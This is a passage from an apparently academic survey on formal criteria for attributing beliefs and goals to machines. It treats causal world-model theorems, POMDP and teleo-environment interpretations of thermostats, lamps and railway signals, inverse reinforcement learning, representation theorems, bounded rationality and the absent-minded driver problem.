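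The investigator describes a series of wards. On each, a share $q$ of the patients come from a town where the authorities vaccinated everybody, and the rest are certain to have the viral infection. The antibiotic is the right drug with probability $qP$ and the antiviral with probability $1 - qP$. When $q$ is small, a good doctor prescribes the antiviral. As $q$ grows, the doctor switches to the antibiotic at the point where the two drugs are equally good:

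$$qP = 1 - qP, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the doctor switches at $q = 0.625$, then $P$ is 0.8. (A doctor who never switches must think the infection is more likely to be viral, and the investigator can then mix in patients who are certain to have the bacterial one.)

The investigator next asks about a town where the authorities vaccinated nobody. If the switch comes at $q = 0.8$, the probability of a bacterial infection there is 0.625. Because the authorities decided who got the vaccine, the difference between 0.625 and 0.8 is an effect of the vaccine and not merely a correlation. The investigator has used the doctor's prescriptions to find a causal relation between vaccination and bacterial infection, neither of which the doctor could observe in any patient.

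The argument also works, less precisely, for a doctor who makes mistakes. Regret is the expected utility a decision maker loses by not choosing optimally. If the doctor's regret never exceeds 0.05, the switch could come anywhere between about $q = 0.594$ and $q = 0.656$, which puts $P$ between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The model may then miss weak causal links. They also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret after such changes.

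The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must cope with every change that fixes or transforms a variable of the environment without reference to the others, and with every random mixture of such changes. The investigator must know the relevant variables and the agent's utility function. The theorem also has exceptions, such as an environment in which a variable affects the spread of outcomes but not their average, and so does not affect the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility.

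A further assumption is that the agent's decision may affect its utility but not the environment that the utility depends on. This holds for the doctor, whose prescription does not change which infection the patient already has, but it excludes the thermostat, whose heater changes the room. Richens and Everitt say that this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to extend to other decisions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states that extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

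### Reading probabilities off a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect the environment. They vary the goal rather than the environment. The agent receives an instruction, such as "get the room warm, then let it cool", and its policy gives an action for each instruction and history. They assume that the agent fully observes its environment and has a deterministic policy. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, and that any state can be reached from any other.

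The room from the heater problem meets these conditions if the sensor is perfect. A heated cold room becomes warm with probability 0.8, and an investigator can recover this number from the policy of an agent that follows instructions well. The investigator tells the agent to heat a cold room ten separate times, letting it cool in between, and to aim for the room to warm up either on at most $r$ of the ten attempts or on more than $r$. The agent can't pursue both goals, so its actions show which one it has chosen.

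With $r = 7$, "more than 7" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.68. With $r = 8$, "at most 8" is better, with a probability of 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" as $r$ goes from 7 to 8, which happens only if the probability of warming is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent would switch between $r = 79$ and $r = 80$, and the range would narrow to between 0.794 and 0.804.

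Real agents are not optimal. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent's probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence. If the true probability of a transition is $P$, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this is about 0.063 with 101 sub-goals and 0.032 with 401, so halving the error requires an agent that can manage goals about four times as long. The error scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a fixed failure rate, but for a nearly optimal agent it falls faster, approaching $1/n$. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if it maintains that rate over long enough sequences.

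There is a proof that, for agents that only have to bring about the right next state, no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work. The probabilities matter once the agent has to compare long courses of action.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals of each length tested. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The procedure can therefore work despite occasional complete failures, at least in an environment this small.

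### A model in the policy, but where in the machine?

Both theorems are about the information in an agent's policy. If two agents in different environments have the same policy and both perform well enough, their environments must be nearly the same, so someone who knows the policy can approximately work out the environment. The policy could still be an enormous table with an entry for every instruction and history. No part of the table would have to correspond to the number 0.8, and the machine would look up its actions without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

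The table also shows that a system can adapt to new goals without adapting when its actions have different effects. It can pursue any goal in the room with a heater, so it contains an accurate model of that room. But if an electrician swaps the heater for a cooler, the table doesn't change, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The thermostat with the extra circuit passes the test by trial and error, although it can pursue only one goal and its policy may reveal very little about the room.

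Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two features of the environment change together at each step because one causes the other. An agent that knows how likely each combination is can achieve every possible goal without knowing which feature is the cause. But once somebody intervenes on one of the features, the agent needs to know which one is the cause.

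The procedure normally recovers the real environment, but it can also recover the agent's beliefs. If the agent does well according to its own model, even if that model is false, the same calculation returns that model with the same error bound. An observer could then discover, for example, that a more capable version of the rewired thermostat still expects its output to heat the room. The observer must assume that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, and must also know which goal the agent is pursuing on each occasion, whereas the harder problem is usually to recover goals and beliefs together.

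The 2025 theorem leaves open what an agent must learn about things it cannot observe directly. The thermostat with a 90% sensor has this limitation, as does any animal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses both this case and randomness, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks theorems about what robust decision-making under uncertainty requires.

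*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model. In that broad sense, it is hardly surprising that a capable agent has one. The error bound in the 2025 result is more informative, because it specifies how accurate the implicit model must be, given the agent's success rate on goals of a given length.

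## Whether the criteria exclude anything and fix one set of beliefs and goals

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test if it is connected to a cooler. Biehl and Virgo's definition is much harder to fail, because the observer chooses the hidden states, the model and the rewards after seeing how the machine works. The observer can therefore interpret nearly every machine as an agent, and most machines in many ways.

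### A goal that no machine can miss

Any Moore machine can be interpreted as an agent acting optimally in a POMDP with a single hidden state. The only possible belief is certainty that the world is in that state. If the model gives every input a fixed positive probability, this belief stays the same after any input, so the attributed beliefs are consistent however the machine moves. If every action also earns a reward of 1, the total discounted reward is $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the machine does, or 10 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Every action then attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, so every output is optimal.

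On the strict reading of Definition 5, the optimal policy gives only one action for each belief, so this interpretation fits only machines that always give the same output, as Dennett's lectern does. If all tied actions count as optimal, the interpretation fits every Moore machine.

On the strict reading, some machines cannot be interpreted as agents. For example, the two states of the noisy copier must carry the same belief under any model, but it outputs 0 in one and 1 in the other, and no single action matches both. If ties are allowed, the noisy copier qualifies, but only for problems in which both outputs are equally good. Neither result is attractive. Under the strict reading, a copier whose memory fails once in a billion steps would not be an agent, even though a perfect copier easily qualifies.

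### A world that copies the machine

Requiring each output to be the only best action would exclude the constant reward, which doesn't favour any output over another. Deterministic machines can still meet this requirement.

A desk lamp with a push button has two states, lit and dark. Each press changes its state, which otherwise stays the same. An observer can suppose that the world contains a hidden thing with two conditions, "lit" and "dark", which also changes with each press. The observer interprets the lamp as certain that the hidden thing is "lit" when the lamp is lit, and certain that the hidden thing is "dark" when the lamp is dark. The reward is 1 if the lamp shines while the hidden thing is "lit" or stays off while it is "dark", and 0 otherwise.

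The same construction works for any deterministic machine. Write $g(i, m)$ for the state that follows state $m$ on input $i$. The hidden states are the machine's own states, and the belief attached to $m$ is certainty that the hidden state is $m$. The model and the reward are

$$\kappa(h', i \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} p(i) & \text{if } h' = g(i, h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \omega(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

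where $p(i)$ is any positive probability for each input. If the machine is in state $m$ and receives $i$, the posterior is certainty that the hidden state is $g(i, m)$. The machine has just moved to $g(i, m)$, which carries exactly that belief. The attributed actions have no effect on the hidden state, so the machine loses nothing later by taking the highest reward now. It earns that reward only by giving the output $\omega(m)$ that it does in fact give. Each output is therefore the unique optimum, and the interpretation passes even the strict reading. Every input is possible under the model, so it does not exploit the freedom that consistency allows after impossible inputs.

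For the bit copier, this construction gives a familiar interpretation in which a fair coin sets the hidden bit and the sensor never errs, so a copied world can be a sensible model. But for the lamp, and for a machine with a million states and an arbitrary table of outputs, the construction only redescribes the wiring in terms of beliefs and desires.

Biehl and Virgo mention that their definition could be used to build an agent discovery algorithm, which would take a machine as input and search for a POMDP interpretation of it. The copy shows that this search would succeed at once on any deterministic machine, so the algorithm would be informative only if its designers limited which POMDPs it could propose.

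### When one input can lead to several states

Suppose the lamp's button is worn, so a press fails to change the state one time in ten. The observer can define the hidden thing to have the same fault. If the lamp is lit and somebody presses the button, the hidden thing becomes "dark" with probability 0.9 and stays "lit" with probability 0.1. The press is the only evidence, so these probabilities are the posterior.

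The lamp ends up either lit or dark. If it is dark, the copy attributes certainty that the hidden thing is "dark", which is more than the evidence supports. If it is still lit, the copy attributes certainty of the opposite. This violates the consistency equation, which requires both next states to carry the same posterior. In the model, the lamp and the hidden thing can each fail to respond to a press, but they fail independently, so the lamp's failure is no evidence about the hidden thing.

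An observer can get round this by adopting a model in which nobody ever presses the button. A press is then impossible according to the lamp's beliefs, so consistency places no limit on what follows it, and the worn lamp passes with "lit" and "dark" as permanent conditions. This does not work for the noisy copier, which is unreliable on both of its inputs, because every model has to allow at least one of them. The observer can also redraw the system's boundary. If the random event inside the button counts as a further input, the rest of the lamp is deterministic and the copy works again.

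### The same result for behaviour

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, in a teleo-environment where success never occurs, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

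A behaviour with any randomness in it can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of other behaviours. Suppose a system tosses a coin to choose between two outputs at the first step and succeeds with probability 0.8 overall. That figure is the average for two systems that each always start with one of the outputs and otherwise behave like the original. Their success probabilities can't both be below 0.8, so at least one of them does at least as well as the original. If the randomness comes later, the behaviour can be split at that point in the same way. Randomness is also never needed for optimality, since for any policy and any teleo-environment, some deterministic policy does at least as well.

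To show that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal somewhere, the proof builds an environment that tests for it. At each step the environment sends a random sensor value and, with probability 3/4, a success. It continues like this as long as the system outputs exactly what the behaviour in question prescribes. After one wrong output, success never comes again. A system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of having had no success after $n$ steps is $(1/4)^n$. A system that gives a wrong third output has had three chances, and with probability 1/64 it has missed all of them and will never succeed. If it would go wrong only after one particular series of readings, the chance of failure is smaller but still positive, since the environment can produce any series. (The number 3/4 has no significance. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would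 do.)

If only one behaviour is optimal in an environment, success there must depend on what the system does in every situation it might meet. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that success in such an environment can never become certain while the optimal system is acting, because from then on any behaviour would be equally good. Every sensor value must also remain possible, because otherwise the system's response to an impossible value could change without affecting success.

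This testing environment is the behavioural counterpart of the copied world. In it, the desk lamp acts as if it believed that it must shine after an odd number of presses or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief will rarely, if ever, help to explain what a real agent does, but their definition allows it. They call the theorem a kind of no-go result. According to the theorem, the only feature that an experimenter could look for in the behaviour of goal-directed systems is a lack of randomness, which the lamp also has.

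The success-based criterion is no stricter if the observer can choose the good set freely. If every combination of machine state and environment state counts as good, every deterministic machine is a good regulator in every environment. Predictive comparison and intervention tests do exclude some systems, because they test the agent description against a rival description or a change in the world.

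### What a fixed problem rules out

Biehl and Virgo's definition still has content, because a given machine and POMDP either meet it or do not. The copied world lets every deterministic machine pass only because the observer writes the POMDP after looking at the machine. If the POMDP is fixed in advance, a machine can fail to meet the definition.

The bit-copying problem shows how much a fixed POMDP excludes. The fair coin, the 90% sensor and the reward for matching the hidden bit stay the same, and the candidates are all deterministic machines with two states, two inputs and two possible outputs. Each of the four combinations of state and input has two possible next states, which gives 16 sets of transitions. Outputs can be assigned to the two states in four ways, so there are 64 machines in all.

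Under this model, a state that follows input 1 must have a different belief from one that follows input 0, so input 1 must always lead to one of the states and input 0 to the other. Only two of the 16 sets of transitions have this property. This also fixes the outputs, because a machine that believes the bit is probably 1 has to output 1. Two of the 64 machines therefore pass, the copier and the same machine with its state names swapped.

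An engineer who has a problem in mind before building a controller can use the definition this way. A biologist usually starts without one and has to find a problem that fits the animal. The more hidden states and rewards the biologist is willing to consider, the less they can conclude from a good fit.

### Opposite goals for one railway signal

The other question is how many non-trivial interpretations a single machine has. Suppose the bit copier controls a railway signal. At each step, the line ahead is equally likely to be occupied or clear, and a track sensor reads 1 or 0. The signal shows red after a 1 and green after a 0. Two interpretations of this machine follow.

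| | Careful signal | Malicious signal |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed chance that the sensor is right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belief after a reading of 1 | train ahead with probability 0.9 | train ahead with probability 0.1 |
| Reward of 1 for | red if there is a train, green if not | green if there is a train, red if not |
| Expected reward per step | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discounted total with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 9 | 9 |

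On the second account, the sensor is wrong 90% of the time and the signal's goal is to show the wrong colour. A reading of 1 then means that the line is probably clear, so the signal should show red, the wrong colour for a clear line, and it does. Both accounts meet Biehl and Virgo's two conditions, with the same outputs and the same reward.

As with the thermostat interpreted as wanting cold, the observer has only swapped the names of the hidden states, which is possible in any POMDP. If the names are only labels, the two accounts are the same account in different notation. They become different claims once the observer says that one of the hidden states is a train. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, both accounts are the same teleo-environment, so the question of which is true does not arise, although a railway inspector needs to know.

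The inspector can test the sensor. If it is right 90% of the time, the signal has a false belief under the malicious account. That doesn't refute the account, because the beliefs in a consistent interpretation can be false. Looking inside the signal doesn't help either, since both accounts attach a belief to each of the same two internal states. The representationalists discussed in *AI Wellbeing* hold that beliefs depend on what is inside the believer, but someone with that view would still need a reason to say that one of these states is about a train being there rather than about the line being clear. The obvious reason is that trains usually cause that state, but this is a fact about the track and the sensor, and Biehl and Virgo's definition leaves such facts out.

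### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Machine learning researchers met a similar problem when inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) asked which reward functions make an agent's policy optimal, assuming that the observer knows how the environment works and sees the whole policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, as in the constant-reward interpretation, and usually many other reward functions also make the observed policy optimal. If a policy is optimal for two reward functions, it is also optimal for their sum and for any positive multiple of either.

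Ng and Russell therefore needed an extra rule for choosing among the solutions. One of their suggestions is to prefer rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin. In the heater problem with a heating cost of $c$, the thermostat's choice beats the alternative by $0.9c - 0.1$ in a warm room and by $0.4 - 0.6c$ in a cold one. Of the costs that fit its behaviour, which run from 1/9 to 2/3, the highest gives the largest total, $0.3 + 0.3c$. The rule therefore attributes to the thermostat a goal under which heating a cold room is no better than leaving it cold. A rule that maximised the smaller of the two margins would choose a cost of 1/3 for the same behaviour, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's rule.

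Identifying an agent's goals is harder if the observer doesn't assume that the agent chooses well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe behaviour as the joint result of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. Many pairs give the same behaviour. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and plan well. She may instead want to lose but always pick the move that serves that goal worst, or she may plan perfectly and want only to make the moves she makes.

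Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, does not identify a player's real goal. A short description of her real goal and way of thinking yields a short description of her moves. A few more words turn this into the contrived account that she wants to make exactly those moves. That account is almost as simple as the true one, and may be simpler if her real way of thinking is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about what counts as acting well, which observation alone cannot supply.

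Levine states the result in terms of beliefs and says that without further assumptions nobody can recover both the goal and the world-model from behaviour, even in principle. Richens and Everitt avoided the problem by assuming that the investigator knows the goal. Similarly, an inspector who knew that the railway signal's goal was to protect trains could rule out the malicious account.

### What decision theorists can fix

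In some settings, choices determine goals almost completely. Levine presents the best-known case, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose someone can compare any two lotteries and her preferences never form a cycle. Suppose also that small changes in probability never abruptly reverse her preferences, and that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change which she prefers. Then she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$, and any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form $au + b$ with $a$ positive.

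For example, an observer could assign a cold room a utility of 0 and a warm room a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a mild room for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a warm room and a 30% chance of a cold one, the mild room has a utility of 0.7. If the observer instead assigned 10 to the cold room and 30 to the warm one, the mild room would have to be 24. The observer chooses the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the agent's preferences determine the other utilities.

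The lotteries specify the probabilities, so the theorem doesn't have to derive her beliefs. Leonard Savage's theorem (1954) derives both beliefs and utilities from preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Under stronger assumptions, it gives one probability function and a utility function that is again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

That result depends on assuming that a prize has the same value in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £10 if tomorrow is cold and winning £10 if it is warm. Under Savage's assumption, she thinks the two are equally likely. But if heating bills make money worth twice as much to her on cold days, her indifference means that she gives cold a probability of only 1/3, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. Her bets are the same in both cases. In a POMDP, the observer can make the reward $r(h, a)$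 depend on the hidden state in any way, so Biehl and Virgo's definition has no counterpart to Savage's assumption.

Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief*, objected that even Savage's uniqueness holds only among representations of one form. A person whose preferences fit a probability function $p$ can also be described by $b = 9p + 1$, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If she ranks acts by weighting utilities with $b - 1$ instead of $p$, she has exactly the same preferences. But $b$ does not obey the laws of probability, because two equally likely alternatives that cover every case get 5.5 each, for a total of 11 instead of 10. Her preferences therefore do not show that the strengths of her beliefs are probabilities. An observer who claims they are needs another reason for using $p$, such as simplicity.

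McGregor and colleagues regard their theorem about deterministic behaviour as loosely comparable to these results, but acknowledge that it fixes less. Utility functions that represent the same preferences differ only by a simple change of scale, whereas very different teleo-environments can single out the same behaviour. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage also assume more information, since their theorist knows how the agent would compare every pair of options, including those it will never face. McGregor and colleagues use only what the system actually does, such as the railway signal turning red or green.

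### How to narrow the choice

One response is to keep only the interpretations that predict better than a mechanical description, as Dennett did to exclude the lectern. The copied world fails this test because it is the whole mechanical description with a reward added. But neither this test nor a preference for simplicity separates the careful signal from the malicious one, because their descriptions are equally long and predict the same colours.

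An observer can also limit which goals to consider. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses for most animals. No such list exists for language models, and researchers dispute whether they have any drives at all. Virgo and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on regulators that some biological theories treat maintaining its own metabolism as more fundamental to an organism than other goals one could attribute to it. A thermostat has no metabolism, so its admissible goals would have to come from its designer or owner.

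Restricting the form of the goal does not exclude interpretations that reward a machine for whatever it does. The copied world rewards the machine for giving the outputs it gives, so suppose we ban rewards that depend on outputs. The observer could then add a hidden marker that switches on when the machine gives its usual output and off when it gives any other, and reward the machine while the marker is on. The reward now depends only on the hidden state, but the machine's usual output is still the only optimal one in every state. To exclude this interpretation, the ban would also have to cover hidden states that merely record what the machine did.

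Requiring beliefs to change with the machine's internal state would exclude the doorstop, whose one belief never changes, but would still admit the lamp, whose beliefs change at every press. Requiring the machine to be intertwined with its world, as Virgo and colleagues describe their detective, comes closer to identifying what the lamp lacks. Nothing the lamp does affects the hidden thing that its supposed goal concerns, and that thing need not exist. But checking this requirement takes knowledge of the machine's real surroundings, and the criterion would then no longer cover an agent that reasons consistently about a world that doesn't exist.

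McGregor and colleagues prefer to keep all the interpretations. Virgo and colleagues sketch two ways to reduce the observer's role without claiming that one interpretation is true. A theorist could study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving it at once, or could find numerical scores by which some choices are better than others.

### Fact, choice or pattern

Although the observer supplies so much, Virgo and colleagues resist the conclusion that agency exists only in the observer's interpretation. They say the interpretation is optional, but the regularities in a system that make it possible are real. They refer to Dennett's later essay *Real Patterns* (1991), which proposed that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more compact than a complete list, even if that description gets some items wrong.

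By that standard, the copied world reveals no pattern, because it can't be shorter than the machine's own table. A short statement of a goal that accounts for thousands of moves does reveal one, and whether such a statement exists does not depend on the observer. The pattern can still be described in different ways. Anyone describing the railway signal has to say that it turns red after a 1 and that this is the better response for something with the attributed beliefs and goal, but descriptions differ on whether the signal is trying to protect trains.

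*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats agency as more of a fact. It defines an intentional agent as one that can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. If treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps even indispensable for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that the system really is one. Evidence can also count against agency. For instance, if a language model gives inconsistent answers to different users, that is some reason to doubt that it has beliefs.

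Under the permissive criteria, inconsistency never counts against a system in that way. If a deterministic model contradicts itself from one prompt to the next, its contradictory answers are still the unique optimum for some teleo-environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* therefore questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. The two positions are closer than they look, because they use "agent" differently. McGregor and colleagues ask whether some agent description is available, and for every system one is. Someone who doubts that the model has beliefs is asking whether any such description is worth using, and in particular whether one that ascribes stable beliefs about ordinary subjects fits the model's answers.

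The answer to that narrower question depends on which subjects and goals the observer chooses, but once they are chosen, a system can fail. The copier problem excluded 62 of 64 machines, and it would exclude the same 62 whoever did the checking. Whether a machine solves a given problem is an objective fact about the machine and the problem. Calling a machine an agent without naming a problem is a much weaker claim than it seems, because someone can always construct a problem that the machine solves.

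## Systems that update or choose imperfectly

A chess program that blunders in one position out of a million still seems to be trying to win. Criteria based on exact optimality rule out that description because they require every output to be the best one. Every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some problem, so an observer could find one in which the blunder is the right move, but would then have to say that the program wanted to blunder. The requirement of exact Bayesian updating is just as strict, and under it the noisy copier had no informative beliefs, however rare its faults.

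An observer can allow for mistakes by comparing a system only with others that share its limits, by letting its beliefs be approximate, or by accepting performance that falls short of optimal by up to some bound. Each method admits some systems that the exact criteria reject, but the observer must also choose the comparison class, the allowed approximation, or the bound.

### Comparing a system with others like it

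Bounded rationality is decision making with limited resources. Some researchers model it by subtracting a penalty for resource use from the reward. McGregor and colleagues instead compare a policy only with others in a constrained class $T$, which is a set of policies, for example all those that a machine with two memory states could carry out. A policy in $T$ is $T$-optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy in $T$ has a higher probability of success there.

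The noisy copier stores the wrong bit 20% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.74, while a perfect copier succeeds with probability 0.9. If the class contains only policies that give each output a probability of at least 0.2 at every step, the best of them gives the more likely bit a probability of 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The noisy copier is then optimal within this class, provided a coin toss also sets its first state, and the observer may attribute the ordinary copying problem to it.

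The observer also wants to keep updating that attribution as the copier runs. The update theorem guaranteed that this was possible for unrestricted policies. Its proof was by contradiction. If some continuation were better than the optimal policy's own, joining it to the beginning of that policy would produce a policy better than the optimal one, which is impossible.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* calls this operation splicing. Splicing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ along a history gives a policy that follows $\pi$ but switches to $\pi'$ once that history has occurred. A class is closed under splicing if it contains every policy made by splicing two of its members along a history that both could produce. The hybrid in the proof then belongs to the class and still contradicts the claim that the original policy was the best member, so the theorem holds. After a history, the policy's continuation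 is compared with the continuations of the class members that could have produced that history.

The noisy copier's class is closed, because if two policies always give every output a probability of at least 0.2, so does any hybrid of them. The class of deterministic policies is also closed, because a hybrid of two deterministic policies is deterministic. The class of policies that may make only one random choice in their lifetime is not closed, because a hybrid might make two. The theorem apparently still holds for this class because a deterministic continuation is always good enough, though the paper asserts this without a formal proof.

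Limited memory causes more trouble, because the machine that performs best overall may not be the best one after the first step. To change its behaviour after one particular history, a machine has to remember whether that history occurred. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a machine with two memory states receives inputs 1 and 2. It must output 3 on the first step and repeat its latest input from then on. Repeating inputs takes both states, but one of them also has to produce the 3, so no two-state machine does both reliably. Consider a machine that outputs 3 with a probability of one in a million and otherwise repeats its inputs. It would almost certainly fail the first step, but if it succeeds, it does better from then on than the machine that is best overall.

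The observer chooses the class of policies, and can make any policy optimal for every problem by choosing a class that contains only that policy. A class based on a memory limit or a known fault rate is easier to defend, because an engineer can check either one without deciding what the machine is for.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may help explain why some attributions are more natural than others. One contrived attribution is that a system believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope. Limiting the policies a system can follow does not by itself exclude this attribution, because a policy that is the best of all policies for some problem is also the best in any smaller class that contains it. Such a limit can therefore only add permissible attributions. To exclude the contrived ones, a theorist would also have to limit the worlds that a bounded system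 can have beliefs about.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the best-known problem about acting without memory. A driver on a motorway can leave at the first exit, which is worth 0, leave at the second, which is worth 4, or drive past both, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

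*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes absent-mindedness from forgetfulness. A forgetful agent has lost some information but has a separate rule for each decision. An absent-minded agent uses one rule for several decisions and cannot tell whether it has already made one of them.

If the driver always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he leaves at the second with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

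$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3.

Tossing a coin at each exit helps because the driver needs to act differently at the two exits but must use the same rule at both. Randomness is never needed when all policies are available, but a policy that improves on the driver's, such as continuing at the first exit and tossing a coin only at the second, requires memory. Tossing one coin before the trip and following the result at both exits would not help, because the expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1.

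Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a practical case in which a company runs copies of a recommendation system on many phones, and the copies cannot communicate during the day. If the copies all follow the same deterministic rule, they show every user the same content and the company learns little. Having each copy choose at random lets the company compare the results of different content.

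Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver's plan could conflict with his judgement on the road. Suppose he has no coin to toss and plans to continue. At an exit, he might think he is equally likely to be at either one, which makes leaving worth 2 and continuing worth 1. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations when planning and when at an exit differ but are not inconsistent.

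One method that Tewolde and colleagues discuss shows the agreement. At an exit, the driver chooses only his present action and assumes he will follow his plan at the other exit. He weights the exits by how often he reaches them. With $p = 2/3$, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so the weights are 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second. Continuing now is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

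The answer depends on restricting the driver to one fixed probability. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) shows that a driver who can use different probabilities for successive choices does better. An observer who also considered these strategies would no longer call the fixed-probability driver optimal.

### Why the driver's attributed beliefs do not update

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* restates the problem with a success event. The motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver succeeds only if he leaves at the second. If he has no memory and leaves at each exit with probability $p$, he succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4. A random policy is therefore the only optimal memoryless policy for this problem. When policies with memory are also allowed, no problem has a random policy as its only optimum.

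Suppose the driver continues past the first exit. Under value-laden filtering, the updated problem is to leave at the next exit. The driver still tosses a fair coin, and now succeeds with probability 1/2. A memoryless driver who continues with probability 0.01 at each exit could also have passed the first exit, and would now succeed with probability 0.99. The fair coin was optimal for the original problem but not for the updated one.

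The theorem fails here because the driver's possible policies are not closed under splicing. The hybrid policy that would restore it is to toss a fair coin at the first exit and nearly always leave at the second, which a driver without memory cannot do.

The attribution that explained why the driver tosses a coin does not update by value-laden filtering. McGregor and colleagues conclude that no attribution to this driver does, which is too strong if read literally. An observer could attribute a world in which success never occurs. Every policy is optimal in that world, and the world is the same after every update, so this attribution does update by value-laden filtering.

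An observer can still describe the driver sensibly by dropping the requirement that he update his beliefs. The driver behaves the same way at every exit, so at each one the observer can attribute to him the decision problem he faced at the start. This accurately describes him as someone who knows the road and the rules but never learns how far he has come.

Checking that a system is optimal within its class can also be hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that, when an agent has imperfect recall, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problems grow. With perfect recall, a fast method can find the best strategy from the complete tree of possible moves. Checking that a forgetful system is doing its best can therefore take more computation than finding the best policy for a system that remembers everything.

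### Beliefs chosen from a limited set

Exact Bayesian updating can produce infinitely many different probabilities, but a small machine can represent only a few. Variational inference, a standard statistical method, handles this by restricting beliefs to a family $\mathcal{B}$, which the observer specifies. After each observation, the system should adopt the belief in $\mathcal{B}$ closest to the exact posterior.

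To define "closest", let $p(h, s)$ be the probability, before the observation arrives, that the next hidden state is $h$ and the observation is $s$. As Levine explains, each candidate belief $q$ receives a score called its variational free energy, where lower is better:

$$F(q, s) = \sum_h q(h) \log \frac{q(h)}{p(h, s)}.$$

Since $p(h, s)$ equals $p(h \mid s)\,p(s)$, we can separate the logarithm into two parts:

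$$F(q, s) = \sum_h q(h) \log \frac{q(h)}{p(h \mid s)} - \log p(s).$$

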